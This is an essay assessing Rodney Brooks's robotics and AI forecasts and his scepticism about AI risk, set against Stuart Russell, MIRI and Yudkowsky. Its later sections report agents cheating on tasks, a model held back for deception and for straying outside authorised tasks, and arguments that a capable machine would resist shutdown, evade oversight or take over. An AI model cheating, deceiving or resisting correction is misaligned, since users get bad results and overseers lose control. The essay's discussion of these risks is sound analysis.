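Supporters of the video approach point to speech recognition, image labelling and LLMs, where learning from huge amounts of data beat hand-designed methods. Brooks replies that engineers had prepared the input in all three cases. They split sound into frequency bands, modelled the structure of image networks on animal vision, and broke text into pieces of words. They could do this because people had long known how to record and transmit sounds, pictures and writing, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

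His second complaint is that researchers usually try to teach robots a "policy", a rule that goes directly from current sensor readings to what the robot should do now. Brooks thinks people instead follow a plan made up of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. If he is right, a robot would have to learn both the planning and the adjusting.

This is a good argument against training on video alone, but a less convincing one for a long delay, because companies could start collecting touch data. Brooks himself describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached, and the robot hand's sensors record touch as the person works. The woman with numb fingers did eventually light the match, so touch may matter more for speed and reliability than for whether a task is possible. Brooks bases his estimate that profitable humanoids with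 even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away on what he calls his third law of robotics, not on anything specific to touch.

Brooks also has a commercial interest here. His company builds warehouse robots on wheels, and investors have asked him why it does so when humanoids are about to take most jobs. But some people who build humanoids have been nearly as cautious. Brooks quotes the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, who told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

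### The "next big thing" in AI

His most debatable score is for AI itself. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it already existed. He now says that this was LLMs. The timing fits very well, since LLMs became the big thing in 2023 and the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design they use, had appeared in June 2017. But LLMs are a form of deep learning, so they don't fit the "beyond deep learning" part of his prediction.

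By the standard Brooks set before ChatGPT, he should have marked himself down. In January 2022 he reviewed the candidates for the next big thing, including transformers, and found that they all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. "If that is all we get I will be terribly disappointed," he wrote, adding that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. Two years later he counted his prediction of a next big thing as fulfilled. One Hacker News commenter called this "clearly false", and another suggested that he put his forecasts on a site such as Metaculus, where someone else would decide the outcome.

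When a reader called Yann objected in 2018 that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, Brooks agreed, but said he expected the hype around it to burst and a new "poster child" to take over. LLMs did replace image labelling as the poster child. Brooks was right that attention would shift, and roughly when, but wrong that the field would have to look beyond deep learning for its next success. That mistake matters more for human-level AI, because his forecasts of centuries assume that deep learning is only a small part of what is needed.

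Brooks was also generous to himself on a related entry. He had predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he judged the prediction fulfilled because outlets such as The Economist had accepted that deep learning was oversold, which is a much weaker claim. In the same review he classed GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, among the year's "overhyped stupidities".

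Brooks may have been too hard on himself about conversational agents. In 2018 he predicted that by 2025 people would be using one that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into repeated patterns. In January 2024 he accepted that agents had met the condition about repetition but not the one about context, since ChatGPT could remember only the current conversation. In January 2026 he marked the whole prediction too optimistic. But by then ChatGPT could save facts about a user and draw on past chats, which is at least a simple form of long-term context. Brooks now wants something like a memory of events, probably a model that keeps updating itself, and an agent that talks as if it understands human emotions and expectations. Current products mostly don't meet these requirements, but he did not include them in his 2018 prediction.

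Some of his worst forecasts were never in the tables. In 2018 he wrote beneath the AI table that progress would come as "point solutions for a long, long time", with no general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things. LLMs are not general in his sense, but a single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, which makes it more than a point solution. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that there "may" be another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, "just around the corner". He gave no date, but nearly three years later it has not come, and AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold.

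### AI software and the open entries

The success of Brooks's predictions about cars and robots suggests expecting much less than company leaders promise. This is riskier for AI software, which has advanced much faster. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 AI was solving open research problems.

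None of Brooks's 2018 predictions is about mathematics or test scores, so we can't tell from his record how well he would have forecast progress in either. His record is a good reason to trust him over the companies on when a robot will be able to help someone out of the bath, but it is little reason to trust him on how quickly AI will improve at work done on a computer.

His newer forecasts will not tell us much more about that. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, looked ahead to January 2036:

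- **Self-driving cars:** Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether they succeed in the US, and profits will depend on how often humans must intervene.
- **Humanoid robots:** dexterity in robots fit for real use will remain "pathetic" beside human hands, and walking humanoids will stay unsafe near people unless they get new kinds of mechanical systems.
- **Neural computation:** several alternatives to today's simple artificial neurons will emerge, but no clear winner.
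- **LLMs:** the useful ones will be able to explain which data led to an answer, and developers will surround them with mechanisms that keep them under control.
- **Quantum computers:** the successful ones will imitate physical systems directly instead of running general-purpose calculations.

Most of these forecasts have no number attached, and Brooks will again judge them himself. In his first review, he counted the source links in Google's Gemini as progress towards explanation. Such links let a user check an answer, but they do not show which training data produced it. If they count, the LLM forecast will be easy to meet.

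No entry in either set gives a date for human-level AI. Of the three 2018 forecasts that come closest, the one with the earliest date is for an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, which Brooks predicted no earlier than 2030. He has never said how he would test it. In 2018 he commented that he would need "a whole new blog post" to explain the entry, and the comment was unchanged in January 2026.

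## If human-level AI were far off, would fear of it be premature?

Brooks has treated his long forecasts as a reason to stop worrying since at least 2014. In the essay that Robohub carried that year, he called fear of intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and "an immense waste of time". By 2019 he had given four reasons:

- Hostile AI would need intentions and an understanding of people that machines do not have.
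- Arguments about an AI of unlimited power are like arguments about magic.
- Merely annoying machines would come before dangerous ones.
- Nobody can foresee the world in which human-level AI would arrive.

Brooks supports some precautions. In his "seven deadly sins" essay, he praised Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, for proposing sensible rules on how people deploy AI. Brooks objected to rules on research and to the idea that controlling a future superhuman machine is an urgent problem.

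### Harm without malice

In 2014 Brooks pointed out that deep learning could identify pictures of cats but gave a machine no goals of its own and little idea of what a cat is, let alone of what people want. He compared fear of AI to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer decides that people can't be trusted and starts killing them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Brooks and others that November in an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes his comment in its reply to Brooks, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Russell worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of badly specified goals. He argued that a capable machine would also try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because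 both help with almost any task.

He put the first problem in mathematical terms. If a system chooses values for n variables but its score depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extremes. For example, a program that runs a factory might be scored only on daily output. If output rises slightly whenever the factory dumps more waste in the river, the program will dump as much as it can, because the river doesn't affect its score. It would do this without malice. MIRI gives a real case of harm without malice. In 2012, defective code in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

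In 2017, Brooks accepted that badly designed scoring rules can cause mild problems. He blamed them for the adverts that people who have just bought an airline ticket keep seeing for flights to the same city. But he rejected the well-known story of a machine that is told to make paper clips and converts all available matter into them. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing.

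Russell replies to Brooks by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an extract from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that a machine may well understand the problems it causes for people, but has no reason to care about them if its goal leaves out what people value. He adds that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

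Russell has the stronger argument here, because Brooks's argument works only if a machine that understood it was harming people would also care, and he never explains why it would. But Russell assumes a very capable machine with a fixed goal, and he does not show that anyone will build one. Today's LLMs learn from text and from feedback on their answers rather than being given one explicit goal, so it is unclear how closely they fit his description.

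AI agents already misbehave in ways that don't require malice. The security startup Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat on tasks and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures don't settle whether the models have intentions, but a cheating agent gives its user a bad result either way. Brooks's 2014 test of whether a machine could mean us harm therefore leaves out a large part of the problem.

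Brooks also compared living with AI to living with horses, which people have done for thousands of years without proof that it is safe, although horses are stronger than we are and have desires of their own. He thought it a "vain hope" to prove that large AI systems are safe, when years of work could not prove even a 1,000-line program secure against hackers. He was too pessimistic about small programs, since Gerwin Klein and colleagues had proved in 2009 that the core of an operating system, with more than 8,000 lines of code, matched its specification. But such a proof doesn't help if the specification leaves out something people care about, which is the hard part of Russell's problem.

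Brooks's comparison with horses is less reassuring than he suggests, because people can out-plan a horse. Russell uses chimpanzees instead, which probably have better short-term memories than humans but still survive only because we allow it.

### Limits and magic

Brooks asks readers to imagine showing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton would see it play music, take pictures and do arithmetic at great speed, but have no idea how. He might expect it to work forever, as a prism does, because he wouldn't know that a battery needs charging. He might also wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks that people who talk about superintelligence are in Newton's position. When Brooks doubts that it will be dangerous, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, a claim that no evidence could refute.

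This complaint is fair for some arguments, because a story in which a machine invents whatever technology the plot requires can't be tested. Brooks also argued that a paperclip machine could not simply take over the world's factories, because changing how a factory's control equipment is wired takes consultants and tradespeople weeks of work.

An AI with limited powers could still be dangerous if it were better than people at the things that matter in a conflict, such as planning and persuasion. Humans have many limits too, but those limits have not protected chimpanzees from us. Russell says the argument that concern is overblown because intelligence cannot be infinite hardly merits refutation, though he does not attribute it to Brooks.

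Newton's ignorance could also lead him to expect too little of the phone. Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that he could use it to talk to people anywhere in the world, and Newton probably would not. If we know as little about future AI as Newton would about the phone, we have no grounds for assuming that future AI will be harmless.

Brooks made the same point about LLMs to Newsweek in 2025: "If it sounds like magic, that means you don't understand". The objection is weaker against claims about systems that already exist, because people can test them. For example, another laboratory could check Gray Swan's cheating rates and might find them wrong.

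### Annoying machines first

Brooks complains that "Hollywood scenarios" change one thing and leave the rest of the world alone. In *Bicentennial Man* a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper, and in *Blade Runner* a detective calls an almost human robot from a coin-operated payphone. Brooks argues that superintelligence would not take anyone by surprise. Merely annoying machines would come first, then really grumpy ones, then belligerent ones somewhat less intelligent than any evil superintelligence. People would have time to change both the machines and their surroundings.

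This is his best argument, and people often behave as he expects. He told Newsweek about hospital robots that carry dirty dishes and sheets to the basement. They stop and block the corridor when staff are trying to get past, so visitors often find them switched off and pushed aside.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 fit the same pattern. The company shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests,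 0.8%. The tests were different, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed the original fault, but the company did notice a problem and hold a model back.

Other developers' results are less encouraging. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that companies can greatly reduce cheating and that some have not done so.

The pattern may also break down as machines improve. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some agents have already acted autonomously and maliciously, which is roughly what Brooks's sequence predicts. But a machine that is good at hiding its actions gives fewer warnings.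 The hospital staff could deal with their robots because the robots were obviously in the way and did not resist being switched off. Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen the off switch and taken steps against it, since it cannot reach its goal once it is off.

Brooks also assumes that annoying machines would arrive well before dangerous ones. MIRI explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set off much of the debate, expects machines far beyond human ability to follow soon after the first human-level one, because AI would take over the work of improving AI. The gap might then be only months. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes Brooks's assumption less safe than it was in 2017.

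People may also see the signs and do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, a month after Brooks's essay. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when two actors sat with them and ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that people look to each other to decide whether an emergency is real, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no such signal for AGI. He thinks experts who cannot see how to build it will feel that it is decades away, possibly until shortly before it arrives. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain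 reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky wrote about signs that AGI is near, and Brooks about signs that machines are becoming dangerous, but both kinds of sign are useful only if people act on them. The public alarm of September 2026 supports each of them in part. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, posted his resignation and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Researchers had discussed those odds in public for years, but most people reacted only when an insider reacted, much as Yudkowsky's account of the smoke experiment would predict. But they reacted well before there was any machine that Brooks would call human-level.

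### Preparing for an unknown world

By 2019 Brooks had a simpler argument. He wrote that if AGI is a long way off, we cannot say "anything sensible today" about its promises or threats. His reason was that climate change, plastic in the oceans and ageing populations will force people to re-engineer the world long before AGI arrives, and nobody can predict what that world will be like.

Russell answers that when to start preparing depends on how long that will take as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. MIRI made the same point with dates close to Brooks's, arguing that it would be little comfort to learn that AGI was 200 years away if safe AGI was 250 years away.

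The asteroid comparison makes early work look easier than it is, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's size and path, while nobody knows how human-level AI will work. MIRI's comparison with cryptographers, who have designed codes to resist future quantum computers, is closer. But those cryptographers had known since 1994 of a specific way such a computer could break existing codes.

Some of the people most interested in AI risk partly agreed with Brooks. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader agreed with most of his statements and thought that safety research was "probably mostly premature". Another also expected AI to be far off but would not endorse the call to relax, arguing that safety work is more likely to succeed if it starts early. That reader accepted that much of the work, but not all of it, had to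 wait until it was clearer which approaches to AGI were promising.

That argument seems about right for 2014, but it is a weaker reason to wait now that researchers can study models that deceive and cheat, even if human-level AI turns out to need a different design. If nothing sensible can be said about AGI's threats, there is also no sound basis for telling people to relax about them.

### Why the median date does not settle it

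Bostrom did not think AGI was about to arrive, but he wanted work to start anyway. MIRI cites a 2013 survey in which leading AI researchers typically gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2070. Bostrom thought they were too confident, and that the chance of it not arriving by 2075, or even 2100, was higher than 10%.

Suppose someone's best guess for human-level AI is 2200, but they allow a 5% chance that it arrives by 2050. Suppose also, for illustration, that if it came that early and nobody had prepared, there would be a 10% chance that it killed everyone. The chance of extinction from AI arriving by 2050 would then be 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If preparation cut the 10% to 9%, the overall risk would fall by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 4 million lives on average.

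This calculation depends on the chance of an early arrival and whether preparation would do any good, not on the year 2200. Brooks has never given a probability for 2050. If the chance were the same every year from 2018, even odds by 2200 would imply about 11% by 2050. He would probably give a lower figure, since he thinks the field still needs new ideas, and in July 2026 he still did not expect a robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050. But even at 0.1%, the same calculation gives 80,000 lives, enough to justify a good deal of research.

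The 10% and the one-point improvement are weak numbers because nobody knows how to measure them. The calculation is a reason to look for useful early work, but it doesn't prove that such work exists, since multiplying an invented probability by 8 billion can justify almost any project.

Major discoveries can come with little warning, which makes the possibility of human-level AI arriving early harder to ignore. In his 2014 comment, Russell answered Brooks's "centuries" with an example from physics. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell acknowledged that the story proved nothing about AI. It is also a hand-picked case, and the first working reactor took another nine years.

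Brooks cited a study of AI forecasts in 2014, and Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote it, told him that it gave no grounds for confidence "in either direction".

Attention to distant dangers does leave less for present ones. Motherboard argued in 2014 that Brooks and the people he criticised were both distracting readers from immediate problems such as killer drones and lost jobs, including jobs that his own Baxter robot might take. Lanier thought society should worry about the drone that does the killing, whether a teenager or an algorithm sends it. But some research addresses both present and future dangers. Research on keeping an AI agent within the tasks its user has authorised is useful today, and would be more useful if agents became much more capable.

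### Brooks since 2025

Brooks does not seem to have commented directly on extinction risk in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is a second-hand account from the technology writer Om Malik, who interviewed him in September 2025. *iRobot Founder* (Meriwether-Hocker, 2025) repeats Malik's summary that Brooks believes humans will do "just fine" in a world full of robots and AI.

Brooks's recent warnings are about unreliable machines, not hostile ones. In the January 2026 scorecard, he describes lawyers and judges whose LLMs invented legal precedents, and recalls that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for using software functions that did not exist. He writes that LLMs cannot be "simply released into the wild" straight from training, and that constraining them is now "where the real action is".
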